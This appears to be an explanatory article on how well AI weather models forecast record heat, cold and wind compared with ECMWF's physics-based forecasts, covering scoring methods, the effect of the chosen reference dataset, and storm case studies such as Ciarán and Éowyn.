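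False alarms may reduce the benefit of later warnings if people stop responding. In the heat example with a C/L of 0.1, HRES is cheaper. But suppose everyone acts on Aurora's warnings, while some people ignore those based on HRES because so many have been wrong. If the warnings cost the same to issue either way, HRES loses its advantage once ignored warnings reduce its potential benefit by 28%. The effect may be smaller in practice, since the public rarely knows which model a warning came from and may not regard 39 °C after a forecast of 41 °C as a false alarm.

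Missed events also damage trust, usually more visibly than false alarms do. Lerch and colleagues collected examples of public reaction, including a 2013 Washington Post headline about the US National Weather Service, which had updated its hurricane warning criteria after criticism over Hurricane Sandy. People rarely investigate false alarms, so a service that wants to set a sensible warning threshold has to keep its own record of them and of how people responded.

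## How AI ensembles perform on record heat, cold and wind

The cost comparison above used models that give a single value for each place and time. Zhang and colleagues had expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records. In October 2026, two teams published tests of AI ensembles on the weather of 2022, which came after the models' training data. Wessel and colleagues examined record heat, and Van Velthoven and colleagues examined record heat, cold and wind. Both teams compared the AI models with the IFS ensemble, ECMWF's set of 50 physics-based forecasts, and in their main tests both found that the AI models did better on record heat.

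### Two scores for probability forecasts

No single afternoon can prove a 20% forecast right or wrong, so researchers score probabilities over many cases. The simplest measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the share of ensemble members above the old record, and o is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Unlike the Brier score, the threshold-weighted CRPS takes into account how far the temperature went beyond the record. It has the same formula as the potential score described earlier, but uses the share of ensemble members at or below each temperature z in place of the recalibrated probabilities.

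Suppose the old record is 40 °C. One five-member ensemble forecasts 37, 38, 39, 39 and 41 °C, which gives a 20% chance of a record. A second forecasts 38, 39, 41, 42 and 43 °C, which gives a 60% chance. If the temperature reaches 42 °C, the first ensemble has a Brier score of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64.

The ensemble's threshold-weighted CRPS covers only temperatures z from 40 °C upwards. Between 40 and 41 °C, 80% of the members lie below z but the observed temperature doesn't, which adds 0.8² = 0.64. Between 41 and 42 °C, all the members lie below z but the observed temperature still doesn't, which adds 1. Above 42 °C, the members and the observed temperature all lie below z, so this range adds nothing and the total is 1.64.

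| | Brier, if it reaches 42 °C | Brier, if it reaches 38 °C | Threshold-weighted CRPS, 42 °C | Threshold-weighted CRPS, 38 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious ensemble | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.64 | 0.04 |
| Bold ensemble | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

If one in four such afternoons reaches 42 °C and the rest reach 38 °C, the cautious ensemble has the better average on both scores (0.19 against 0.31 for Brier). If half of them reach 42 °C, the bold ensemble does (0.26 against 0.34). A forecaster can improve the April study's RMSE on records by exaggerating, but can't improve either of these scores that way in the long run.

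Both teams report the percentage by which an AI model's average score was lower than the IFS ensemble's. They adjusted the scores for ensemble size, so having more members did not by itself improve a model's score.

### Record heat in 2022

Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2, with 64 members, and the operational version of GenCast, with 56. Both models start from ECMWF's operational analysis. Their developers had trained them further on HRES-fc0, and the team checked the forecasts against the same dataset. The forecasts began at midnight UTC and ran for up to five days. As in April, a record had to exceed the ERA5 maximum for 1979 to 2017 in that cell and month. Unlike in April, the team compared each hour only with the same hour in earlier years, so an unusually warm night could also set a record.

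| | Brier gain, hottest 10%, 72 hours ahead | Brier gain, records, 72 hours ahead | Records above every member, 12 to 120 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 23% | 24% | 9–17% |
| GenCast, operational | 16% | 21% | 11–21% |
| IFS ensemble, post-processed | 11% | 14% | 9–16% |
| IFS ensemble, raw | – | – | 39–45% |

As the threshold rose from the hottest 10% of values to records, WeatherNext 2's advantage stayed about the same and GenCast's grew. The pattern was the same for the threshold-weighted CRPS. The advantage should have shrunk if the AI ensembles had a ceiling near the edge of their training data. Both AI models were significantly better than the raw IFS ensemble at every threshold and lead time, although their advantage narrowed as lead time grew. For the hottest 1% of values, it fell from about 30% at 12 hours to between 14% and 18% at five days.

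The AI probabilities were also more reliable. For every 100 records that WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied, 97 occurred, and GenCast was almost as close. The raw IFS ensemble tended to forecast too few records, partly because its members were too similar to one another. At short lead times, their typical spread was only 65 to 70% of the typical error of their average, when the two should be about equal. Observed temperatures that fell outside the ensemble's range were usually above it.

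The 72-hour figures mostly describe nights, because at midnight UTC it is night over about 64% of the world's land. The AI models' advantage was consistently larger at lead times ending at noon UTC, so the table probably understates their advantage for daytime heat. But the raw ensemble's probabilities were much better calibrated by day, so its shortfall at 72 hours doesn't apply directly to afternoon heat warnings.

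A record can fall outside the ensemble's range, and so count in the last column of the table, even when every member predicted a record. Suppose the old record is 38 °C, all 50 members lie between 38.5 and 39.5 °C, and the afternoon reaches 40 °C. The temperature is above every member, but the ensemble gave a record a 100% chance. Wessel and colleagues conclude from this column that forecasters using the raw IFS ensemble would miss records "entirely" much more often. The figures don't quite support that, since they don't show how many members had passed the old record. The Brier score is better evidence of whether a forecaster would have expected a record.

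Results also differed widely between regions. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's gain was largest in Asia, at over 30%. In Australia and the rest of the southern hemisphere outside the tropics, it was only 9 to 12% for records, and GenCast's was 1 to 2%. A single heatwave can strongly affect a region's score in a one-year test, so the Australian weather service would need several more years of results before relying on either figure.

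Some records in the test may also not require WeatherNext 2 to extrapolate beyond its training data. That data ran to 2021, so a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum may already have occurred in the same place between 2018 and 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using all years up to 2021 to calculate the previous records.

### How much post-processing helps the IFS ensemble

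Few weather services use a raw ensemble, so the post-processed version is a fairer opponent. Wessel and colleagues used a common method called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which replaces the members with a bell curve:

corrected mean = a + b × ensemble mean + seasonal adjustment

corrected variance = c + d × ensemble variance

They used forecasts made in 2018 and 2019 to estimate the numbers a to d and the seasonal adjustment for each grid cell and lead time. If an ensemble is usually 1 °C too cool and its members are too close together, the correction shifts the curve toward warmer temperatures and widens it.

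This step improved the Brier score on records by 14%, more than half of WeatherNext 2's 24% improvement. Both AI models still did significantly better on extremes in 279 of 280 comparisons with the corrected ensemble. The corrected ensemble forecast too many records, apparently because a bell curve gives too much probability to extreme heat. That helps explain its excellent result in the last column of the table, because a forecast that is too wide will rarely leave an observed record outside its range.

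A weather service could probably do better than this. ECMWF was running older versions of its model in 2018 and 2019, so some of the corrections may no longer have suited the 2022 forecasts. Wessel and colleagues also note that weather services use more complex corrections, combine several models and have meteorologists review the result.

But weather services can correct AI ensembles too, and the team tested only raw ones. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) found that EMOS improved ECMWF's AI ensemble about as much as it improved physics-based ones. That test covered ordinary temperatures in the UK, so it is only indirect evidence about records. Still, it gives little reason to expect that better post-processing alone would put the IFS ensemble ahead.

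### London, Paris and Brussels in July 2022

Wessel and colleagues looked more closely at 19 July 2022, during the heatwave in which the UK first reached 40 °C. They compared forecasts for noon UTC in three cities, where temperatures exceeded each city's 1979–2017 record for that hour and month.

In London, all the models gave similar forecasts four and a half days ahead. As the day approached, the raw IFS ensemble's forecasts narrowed around a temperature that was too low. At both 36 and 12 hours ahead, all 50 members forecast temperatures below the one observed. The AI ensembles, especially GenCast, still gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the observed one.

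This error is particularly awkward for forecasters, who normally trust an ensemble more as its members converge. At 84 hours, when the observed temperature was also above every member, HRES predicted a higher temperature than the ensemble's average. A forecaster with both products could have taken that as a hint of greater heat, but HRES doesn't provide a probability.

All the models captured the event in Paris, but the AI ensembles converged on the right temperature earlier. In Brussels, the AI forecasts were too hot at first and improved closer to the day, while the IFS ensemble was too cool at every lead time shown, even after post-processing. A service relying on AI there might have overstated the heat in its first warnings.

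### Results at weather stations

Zhang and colleagues had suggested checking forecasts against direct measurements, and Wessel and colleagues did so at 5,778 weather stations. They took each forecast from the nearest land grid cell and compared each station with its own 1979–2017 record.

| Compared with the raw IFS ensemble | Brier gain, 72 hours ahead | Brier gain, 84 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
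| WeatherNext 2 | 10% | 19% |
| GenCast, operational | 7% | 16% |

At 72 hours, these gains are less than half the size of those measured against HRES-fc0. Some of the advantage on the grid may therefore come from the AI models having learned to reproduce HRES-fc0, but a real advantage remains. Neither AI model trained directly on the station data, although both ERA5 and HRES-fc0 incorporate it.

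For station records, 50 to 52% were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the IFS ensemble.

A global AI ensemble that beats the IFS ensemble may still be less accurate than the best physics-based forecast available to a national weather service. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues compared ECMWF's AI ensemble with MOGREPS-UK, a regional physics-based ensemble that the Met Office runs on a grid of about 2 km. At UK stations between November 2024 and January 2025, MOGREPS-UK forecast midnight temperatures better up to four days ahead, and the AI ensemble was slightly better on day five. The comparison didn't cover record-breaking weather.

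### Thresholds beyond the old record

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and three other AI ensembles: the research models ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast, and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast that runs on a coarser grid. Those three were trained on ERA5 data up to 2018 or 2019. The team compared all the forecasts on a 1.5° grid at two, five, seven and ten days ahead, treating ERA5 as the truth.

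They also raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps:

threshold = old record + k × s

Here, s describes how much that month's highest temperature varies from year to year in that place. If the old July record is 40 °C and s is 1.5 °C, setting k to 2 raises the threshold to 43 °C. For cold, the threshold moves down.

The table shows how much the four AI ensembles improved on the IFS ensemble's threshold-weighted CRPS:

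| | Old record, 2 days ahead | Old record, 10 days ahead | k = 2, 2 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% | 2–10% | 55–62% |
| Cold | 34–41% | 9–17% | 20–42% |

ArchesWeatherGen had the largest two-day gains at the old record for both heat and cold. For heat, the gains grew as the threshold rose, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling. For cold, they shrank for three of the models but grew for WeatherNext 2. Even ten days ahead, the only cold result worse than the IFS ensemble's was U-Cast's at k = 2, by about 4%.

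The results for k = 2 are based on very few events. Only 28 of nearly five million combinations of grid cell and time exceeded that heat threshold in 2022, and some of the 28 probably belong to the same heatwaves. The corresponding counts were 203 for cold and 200 for wind.

### Why much of the heat gain comes from days without a record

Few events reach the most extreme thresholds, so a model can greatly improve its score by not forecasting records that never happen. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore split each gain into the part from cases where a record occurred and the part from cases where none did.

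In heat forecasts made two days ahead, with the threshold set at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from cases in which no record was set. For the other three models the share was 54 to 58%, so they also did clearly better on the records that occurred. At k = 2, ArchesWeatherGen, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini all did worse than the IFS ensemble on the 28 cases that crossed the threshold. Their overall scores were still better because they gave less probability to extreme heat at other times.

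Two days ahead, the IFS ensemble's probabilities implied 8.3 cases beyond k = 2 for every one in ERA5. U-Cast and GenCast-mini also implied too many, at 2.2 and 2.5, while ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 implied too few, at 0.64 and 0.68.

This seems to contradict Wessel and colleagues, who found that the same ensemble forecast too few heat records, but the two teams used different thresholds, grids and reference data. Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5 both to set the previous records and to check the forecasts, and the IFS model's climate differs somewhat from ERA5's. If IFS usually runs 1 °C hotter than ERA5 in some region, its forecasts of ordinary hot days there can be counted as forecasts of a record. Van Velthoven and colleagues accept that part of the AI models' growing advantage may come from this mismatch.

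Fewer false alarms still help, especially for users who find it expensive to act on a warning. Users who can act cheaply mainly need an ensemble that detects the heat that occurs, and on this evidence WeatherNext 2 is little better for them than the IFS ensemble. Wessel and colleagues' results are more favourable to WeatherNext 2, but they used HRES-fc0, which the model had trained on.

The evidence on cold is stronger in this respect. At k = 2, two days ahead, all four AI models did better than the IFS ensemble on the cold records that occurred. WeatherNext 2's average score on those cases was 0.38 °C, about half the IFS ensemble's 0.74 °C. About 86% of GenCast-mini's gain came from these cases. But the year's cold records were concentrated in South America and the nearby Pacific, so a few outbreaks may account for much of this result.

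### Mixed results on wind

Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS ensemble's threshold-weighted CRPS for wind records by 16 to 19%. GenCast-mini was 29% worse than the IFS ensemble at that range and did worse at every other lead time too. It is a deliberately small model, so its result is weak evidence of how the full version of GenCast would perform.

The advantage was also less durable than for temperature. Ten days ahead and at k = 2, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were both about 5% worse than the IFS ensemble. WeatherNext 2's probabilities in those forecasts implied more than five times as many cases as occurred. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat the IFS ensemble at every lead time and every threshold up to k = 2.

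When the team scored whole forecasts only on the wind records that occurred, even ArchesWeatherGen's two-day error was 31% higher than the IFS ensemble's, and U-Cast's was 27% higher. Because of the forecaster's dilemma, this result doesn't prove that the IFS ensemble is better. But it resembles the April finding that AI models make larger errors on record winds, and a service should be slower to rely on AI ensembles for wind than for heat.

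### How the choice of truth changes the ranking

Both teams found that ERA5 and HRES-fc0 often disagree about whether a record occurred. In Wessel and colleagues' data for 2022, ERA5 has 622,799 cases of record heat and HRES-fc0 has 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. About half of the ERA5 records and 60% of the HRES-fc0 records therefore have no match in the other dataset. Many of the unmatched cases fall on nearby days or in neighbouring cells.

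Much of the disagreement is systematic. HRES-fc0 is cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics and South and East Asia, but warmer in parts of the Arctic and the northern mid-latitudes. The two also differ in mountains, where HRES-fc0's finer grid captures more detail. (In their main text, Wessel and colleagues give the two resolutions the wrong way round, but their appendix has them right.)

These differences can make a major heatwave almost disappear in one dataset. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the heatwaves in India and Pakistan in March 2022 and in China's Yangtze basin that summer stand out in ERA5 but look weak in HRES-fc0. One reason is that both teams took the old records from ERA5, because HRES-fc0 has no comparable history. A heat "record" in HRES-fc0 is therefore a value above ERA5's old maximum. Where HRES-fc0 is cooler than ERA5, a genuine record may not exceed that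 maximum.

The choice of reference dataset can reverse a ranking. Suppose ERA5 gives 40.0 °C for an afternoon and HRES-fc0 gives 39.0 °C. If one model forecasts 39.2 °C and another forecasts 39.7 °C, the first is closer to HRES-fc0 and the second is closer to ERA5. A model that has learned from one dataset will tend to share its systematic differences from the other, and therefore score better against the dataset it learned from.

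In a test on 2020 weather, Wessel and colleagues also included a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5. It clearly beat the IFS ensemble on record heat when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all the models when scored against HRES-fc0. The operational AI models instead lost most of their advantage when scored against ERA5. The IFS ensemble then had the better Brier score on records at 72 hours, though not at 84 hours. Most of the AI models' deficit came from records that appear only in HRES-fc0, because forecasts of these records counted as hits against HRES-fc0 but as false alarms against ERA5.

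The three ERA5-trained models in Van Velthoven and colleagues' study were similarly sensitive to the choice of truth data. When the team used HRES-fc0 as the truth instead, those models generally did worse than the IFS ensemble at the old heat record, though they mostly beat it again at thresholds further beyond the record. Measured against HRES-fc0, two-day forecasts of ordinary temperatures from WeatherNext 2, which had extra training on that dataset, were 31% better than the IFS ensemble's, while those from the other three models were 43 to 61% worse.

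Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 more reliable because it has a finer grid, uses a newer version of the model and takes in more observations. When they treated the disagreement between the datasets as random error and adjusted the Brier scores for it, the operational AI models scored better with either dataset as the truth. The adjustment is only a rough check because much of the disagreement isn't random, so the station results are better evidence that the advantage is real.

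### The April comparison with both datasets

When Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the April comparison using HRES-fc0 instead of ERA5 as the ground truth, the ranking of HRES and the AI models on record heat reversed. The same reversal occurred for ordinary temperatures, so it isn't specific to extremes. Measured against ERA5, GraphCast's two-day RMSE was 0.98 °C and HRES's was 1.60 °C. Measured against HRES-fc0, GraphCast's was 1.36 °C and HRES's was 0.96 °C.

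The choice of data also changed which model was best at forecasting whether a record would occur. The team combined precision and recall into one number, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 if a model gets no records right. These are the results two days ahead:

| | Heat, ERA5 | Heat, HRES-fc0 | Cold, ERA5 | Cold, HRES-fc0 | Wind, ERA5 | Wind, HRES-fc0 |
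|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| GraphCast | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| FuXi | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

All three AI models beat HRES on heat and cold when scored against ERA5, but lose to it when scored against HRES-fc0. On wind, they are close to HRES when scored against ERA5 but far behind it when scored against HRES-fc0.

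Neither column shows which model would have served the public better. Checking HRES against ERA5 penalises it for differing from a dataset it was never meant to reproduce, and checking these AI models against HRES-fc0 penalises them for the same reason. In Zhang and colleagues' own test on common data, HRES beat even the version of GraphCast with extra training on HRES-fc0. The rerun therefore makes the April result for temperature much less certain but doesn't overturn it.

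### Consequences for the April advice

The April paper called for more rigorous testing before anyone relied solely on AI for warnings. That testing has begun for record heat, and most of it favours AI ensembles. A service that already uses the IFS ensemble has good reason to add an AI ensemble and take its heat probabilities seriously, especially when it gives a much higher chance of a record than the IFS ensemble. Engelke told KIT that physics-based models "remain indispensable". For the accuracy of heat forecasts, that claim no longer has much support, though AI ensembles still need a physics-based starting state.

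The case for relying on AI alone is much weaker. Both teams' main results come from 2022, so they cover the same heatwaves and aren't two independent tests. That year was also the third La Niña year in a row, and La Niña tends to make heat records near the equator less common. A year with a strong El Niño could give a different result.

Since then, ECMWF has also moved the IFS ensemble to a finer grid, which may have narrowed the gap, particularly in mountains, where the AI models had some of their largest gains. The AI models have newer versions too, so the ranking could move in either direction if researchers reran the comparison with current versions.

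The October wind results don't cover the gusts that many warnings depend on. Van Velthoven and colleagues used wind speeds at two moments each day on a coarse grid, but a gust that brings down trees lasts seconds and may affect only a small part of one grid cell. Neither study included rainfall, so they give flood forecasters no new reason to rely on an AI ensemble.

A newer review, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), still gives physics-based models the advantage on records. It examined 73 peer-reviewed papers and found that AI models mostly do better on ordinary temperature extremes but underestimate records. The formal review excluded preprints, including both October studies, and its conclusion on records rests on one global evaluation and several case studies. Messori and colleagues describe the evidence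 on ensembles as more limited but cite an earlier test in which GenCast had better Brier scores than the IFS ensemble for extreme heat, extreme cold and high winds.

The April team doesn't appear to have published the tests of AI ensembles that it mentioned to Dumé in June. Those tests could help settle how AI ensembles perform on record weather if they cover several years and include station measurements, especially for wind, where the October studies leave the most doubt.

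## What individual heatwaves and windstorms show about relying on AI alone

The October studies averaged their results over a whole year of weather, so they don't show how good the forecasts were before a particular disaster. Other researchers have compared AI and physics-based forecasts for individual events. AI models forecast the path of most storms well and beat HRES on one severe freeze, but they repeatedly underestimated the strongest winds.

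### The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave

In late June 2021, temperatures in western Canada reached 49.6 °C, beating the national record by 4.6 °C. The heatwave killed more than 1,400 people in a region where many homes have no air conditioning. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet. Three of the four people who wrote the April study were on that team.

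When forecasting more than a week ahead, all the models did much worse than in a normal summer. In the grid cells nearest Vancouver and Seattle, their largest errors were at least twice the usual error for a ten-day HRES forecast, or about 5.6 °C. In Portland they reached about four times the usual error, or 15 °C.

In forecasts made up to six and a half days ahead, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models for the peak of 27 to 29 June over the region as a whole. In the summer of 2022, which had no extreme heatwave there, the AI models had done better. Their errors during the heatwave were up to three times as large as in 2022, while HRES's errors were up to twice as large. These ratios are rough because the peak lasted only three days.

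In the three cities, however, the errors of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as large as those of HRES. A forecaster in Seattle using either model would probably have issued much the same warning as one using HRES. FourCastNet would have been a worse choice, because it forecast extreme heat over too small an area. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts showed extreme heat over too large an area and would have led to warnings in places that didn't need them. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecast the sharp drop in temperature after the peak better than HRES did, which would have helped a city decide how long to keep its cooling centres open.

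A newer AI model, ECMWF's AIFS, did better on the same heatwave. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on a standard set of disasters, using weather station measurements where possible. AIFS was the only AI model to beat HRES on the heatwave's highest temperature at every lead time. But no AI model beat HRES on the night-time temperatures, which matter because people need cool nights to recover.

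All the AI models also beat HRES on less extreme days, so a warm bias alone doesn't seem to explain why AIFS did well. But its training data may have included the heatwave. McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that developers sometimes train recent models on the whole ERA5 archive, including the test years.

### Humid heat in South Asia and a freeze in Texas

Heat is more dangerous in humid air because sweat evaporates more slowly. The heat index combines temperature and humidity into a "feels like" temperature. By the US formula, an afternoon at 35 °C feels like 37 °C if the relative humidity is 40% and like 45 °C if it is 60%. The "danger" category starts at a heat index of 41 °C, so a model that gets the temperature right but the humidity wrong can put the afternoon in the wrong category.

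In April 2023, the heat index in large parts of India and Bangladesh reached the "danger" category or the one below it. Pasche and colleagues couldn't calculate the index properly from the AI forecasts because none of the three models predicted humidity near the ground. Instead, the researchers used humidity at a slightly higher level, which GraphCast and Pangu-Weather do predict. Both models underestimated the heat index over Bangladesh, by more than HRES did. A warning based on them alone would have understated the danger where it was greatest. The size of the error is uncertain because ERA5 and HRES-fc0 differed widely in their values for humidity near the ground.

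The AI models did better in February 2021, when a winter storm burst water pipes and caused blackouts across Texas. Pasche and colleagues calculated the wind chill, which combines cold and wind, for College Station. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had much smaller errors than HRES, so a service using either would have had a better forecast of the cold, but every model was still too warm at long lead times. FourCastNet did worst, with errors sometimes above 40 °C.

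### Storm Ciarán

Storm Ciarán reached the English Channel on 2 November 2023. It killed at least 16 people and left about 1.2 million households in northern France without electricity. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts of the storm from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet. All four models started from ECMWF's operational analysis 48 hours before the winds peaked.

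| | Peak wind at 10 m | Lowest pressure |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF operational analysis | 34 m/s | 954 hPa |
| ERA5 | 30 m/s | 954 hPa |
| Six physics-based forecasts | 30–40 m/s (HRES: 36) | 950–953 hPa |
| Four AI forecasts | 25–26 m/s | 951–955 hPa |

The AI models forecast the storm's path and its rapid deepening about as well as the physics-based models did. England had never recorded pressure that low in November, but ERA5 contains many winter storms that developed similarly. The good pressure forecasts therefore fit the earlier evidence that AI models can forecast a local record if they were trained on similar weather elsewhere.

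The AI forecasts underestimated the winds. On the Beaufort scale, the forecast 25 m/s is force 10 ("storm"), while 34 m/s is force 12 ("hurricane force"). A service relying on AI alone would have warned of a damaging storm in roughly the right place, but two steps too low on the scale. Because 25 m/s is well above most warning thresholds, a yes-or-no rule would still have produced a warning for the worst-hit coasts. The error would have mattered more inland, where winds were weaker and an underestimate of several metres per second could have meant no warning.

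Even in forecasts made only a day ahead, the AI models' strongest winds about a kilometre above the ground were still 4 to 8 m/s too weak.

### More than 1,000 other storms

Ciarán might have been an unusual case, so several of the same researchers tested forecasts for a whole winter. In *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026) tracked 1,008 cyclones between October 2023 and March 2024. They compared ECMWF's single physics-based forecast with seven AI models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, AIFS and Aurora.

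The AI models again forecast the storms' paths well. Most were about as accurate as the physics-based model up to ten days ahead, and AIFS and FuXi were more accurate at four to eight days. But FuXi, Aurora and FengWu, a Chinese model, moved storms too slowly in longer-range forecasts. Dacre and colleagues estimate that if a forecast storm moves 15 km/h too slowly for a day, it arrives about 12 hours late.

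All seven AI models underestimated the peak winds, whereas the physics-based model had no bias. Six hours into the forecast, the AI models' peak winds were typically wrong by 2 to 3 m/s. The errors were larger when winds exceeded 21 m/s, which is when people most need a warning.

The test favoured the physics-based model because that model started from the same ECMWF analysis used to check the forecasts, while the AI models started from ERA5. When Dacre and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 instead, their errors shrank, but even the best AI model underestimated peak winds by 1 to 1.5 m/s.

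An error of that size sounds small, but damage rises steeply with wind speed. Dacre and colleagues estimate that forecasting a 25 m/s wind 1 to 1.5 m/s too low would underestimate the damage by 12 to 19%. They get this by cubing the wind speed. Many loss formulas instead cube only the part of the wind above a threshold, which makes the error far more important. If damage starts at 20 m/s, a forecast of 23.5 instead of 25 m/s gives

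(23.5 − 20)³ / (25 − 20)³ = 0.34

or about a third of the true damage.

Dacre and colleagues conclude that current AI models "should not be used to issue wind warnings". This is stricter than the April paper's advice not to rely on them alone. The results clearly support their conclusion for uncorrected single forecasts, but the researchers didn't test whether post-processing could remove the bias or whether AI ensembles would do better.

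### Why peak winds are harder than temperature

A heatwave usually covers hundreds of kilometres, so a forecast that puts it 50 km too far east will still be nearly right in most places. The strongest winds in a storm like Ciarán blow in a narrow band beside a sharp front, so the same error can put them over the wrong city.

Suppose a band of 36 m/s winds will cross one of three neighbouring districts, each equally likely, and the other two will have 24 m/s winds. A model that predicts the average will forecast 28 m/s for all three. The average is right, but the forecast leaves out the 36 m/s winds that one district is certain to get.

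Averaging can weaken winds even when their speed is certain. AI models usually forecast wind as two components, one west to east and one south to north. If the wind will blow at 30 m/s either from the west or from the south, with equal chances, the average of each component is 15 m/s. The forecast speed is then

√(15² + 15²) = 21 m/s

although the wind will be 30 m/s either way. Pasche and colleagues report that GenCast's developers suggested this as a reason why GraphCast does worse on wind speed than on the separate components.

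Grid resolution also matters. Some of the most damaging winds come from sting jets, streams of air that descend from the storm's cloud and strike an area perhaps 50 to 100 km across. ERA5's 31 km grid has only two or three boxes across such an area. But resolution can't fully explain why the AI models' winds were too weak in Ciarán. ERA5 itself had a peak of 30 m/s, and physics-based forecasts made with the ERA5 system didn't have this shortfall. The AI models, by contrast, made the storm's fronts too smooth.

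In *Evaluating the forecast skill of machine-learning weather prediction models*, Hewitt, Volonté and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models on six damaging UK storms from the same winter. The models generally forecast winds from broad airstreams well but underestimated those from smaller features. A finer grid did not solve the problem on its own, as a version of Aurora with a 0.1° grid (about 11 km) was no better at extreme winds than the coarser models.

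Many AI models also give output only every six hours. A band of wind 100 km wide that moves at 60 km/h passes over a town in less than two hours, so it can come and go between two forecast times.

Windstorm damage often comes from gusts. During Ciarán, instruments at Pointe du Raz in Brittany recorded a gust of 57.5 m/s, far above the highest wind in the analysis. Physics-based systems such as ECMWF's include a separate estimate of gusts, but many AI models don't. A forecaster can multiply the AI model's wind by a typical factor, but that also multiplies its error. If the factor is 1.5 and the model forecasts 25 m/s for a wind that reaches 34 m/s, the gust estimate is about 38 m/s instead of 51 m/s.

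### Storms Éowyn and Amy

ECMWF's newer AI models had similar trouble in 2025. *Severe storms in the age of machine learning* (Karmouche, Hewson and Magnusson, 2026) compared the centre's physics-based control forecast with AIFS Single, which produces one forecast, and with the control member of the AIFS ensemble.

For Storm Éowyn, which hit Ireland in January, both AI forecasts made two days ahead predicted the storm's structure correctly and its central pressure only about 4 hPa too high. But as the storm crossed Ireland, the AI models weakened the winds above the ground near its centre, while the physics-based forecast correctly kept them strong. A service relying on AIFS alone would have known that a severe storm was coming but could have underestimated its winds over land.

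In October, Storm Amy brought damaging winds to Scotland. Both AI forecasts from the day before underestimated the peak, although the ensemble member, at about 27 m/s, came closer than AIFS Single. It's hard to say how large the errors were because the area had few weather stations and the storm put the one at Tiree out of action.

Training for an ensemble therefore seems to help, but both models still have a grid of about 32 km, produce output only every six hours and don't forecast gusts. Karmouche and colleagues also warn against judging an ensemble by one member. They expect the gap to narrow as ECMWF develops higher-resolution AI models, but for now they consider physics-based models essential for forecasting the most damaging winds.

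### Tropical cyclones

A tropical cyclone forecast has two main parts, the track (where the storm goes) and the intensity (its strongest sustained wind). Large-scale winds steer the storm, so a model can forecast the track well without representing the small core that determines the intensity.

The first AI models fit this pattern. In *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024), DeMaria and colleagues tested four of them on storms from May to November 2023, under the conditions forecasters work in. The track forecasts were useful, with an average error of about 300 km five days ahead, but the intensity forecasts had larger errors than a simple baseline that uses only a storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms.

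The team also tested whether uncertainty about a storm's position could explain the weak winds. They took an idealised storm with a peak wind of 27 m/s, the AI models' average at the start, and shifted it by distances typical of the models' track errors. The resulting wind weakened over time, but more slowly than in the AI forecasts, where winds dropped rapidly in the first 12 hours. Position errors therefore explain only part of the weakness. On average, the real storms strengthened slowly for the first three days.

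Google DeepMind has since built an ensemble specifically for tropical cyclones and trained it on records of past storms as well as reanalysis data. In 2025, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) used AI models in its live forecasting for the first time. NHC's official evaluation, *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), compares the average of DeepMind's ensemble with NHC's own forecasts and with other models.

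| 2025 season | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | DeepMind slightly better than NHC up to 72 hours ahead | NHC best at 12 and 96 hours, and about level with DeepMind at other lead times |
| Eastern North Pacific | DeepMind better than NHC from 48 to 120 hours ahead | DeepMind the best individual model up to 48 hours; physics-based regional hurricane models better further ahead |

ECMWF's global physics-based model had little or no skill in forecasting intensity in either ocean, so weak intensity forecasts aren't unique to AI models. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, beat the physics-based model on track in 2025 but had no skill on intensity. This may be fixable, as *AIFS-TC* (2026) describes a simple correction that makes AIFS competitive with the leading operational intensity forecasts.

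Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, found that DeepMind's model had the best track forecasts in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. These latest figures for 2026 are unofficial and run to 6 September.

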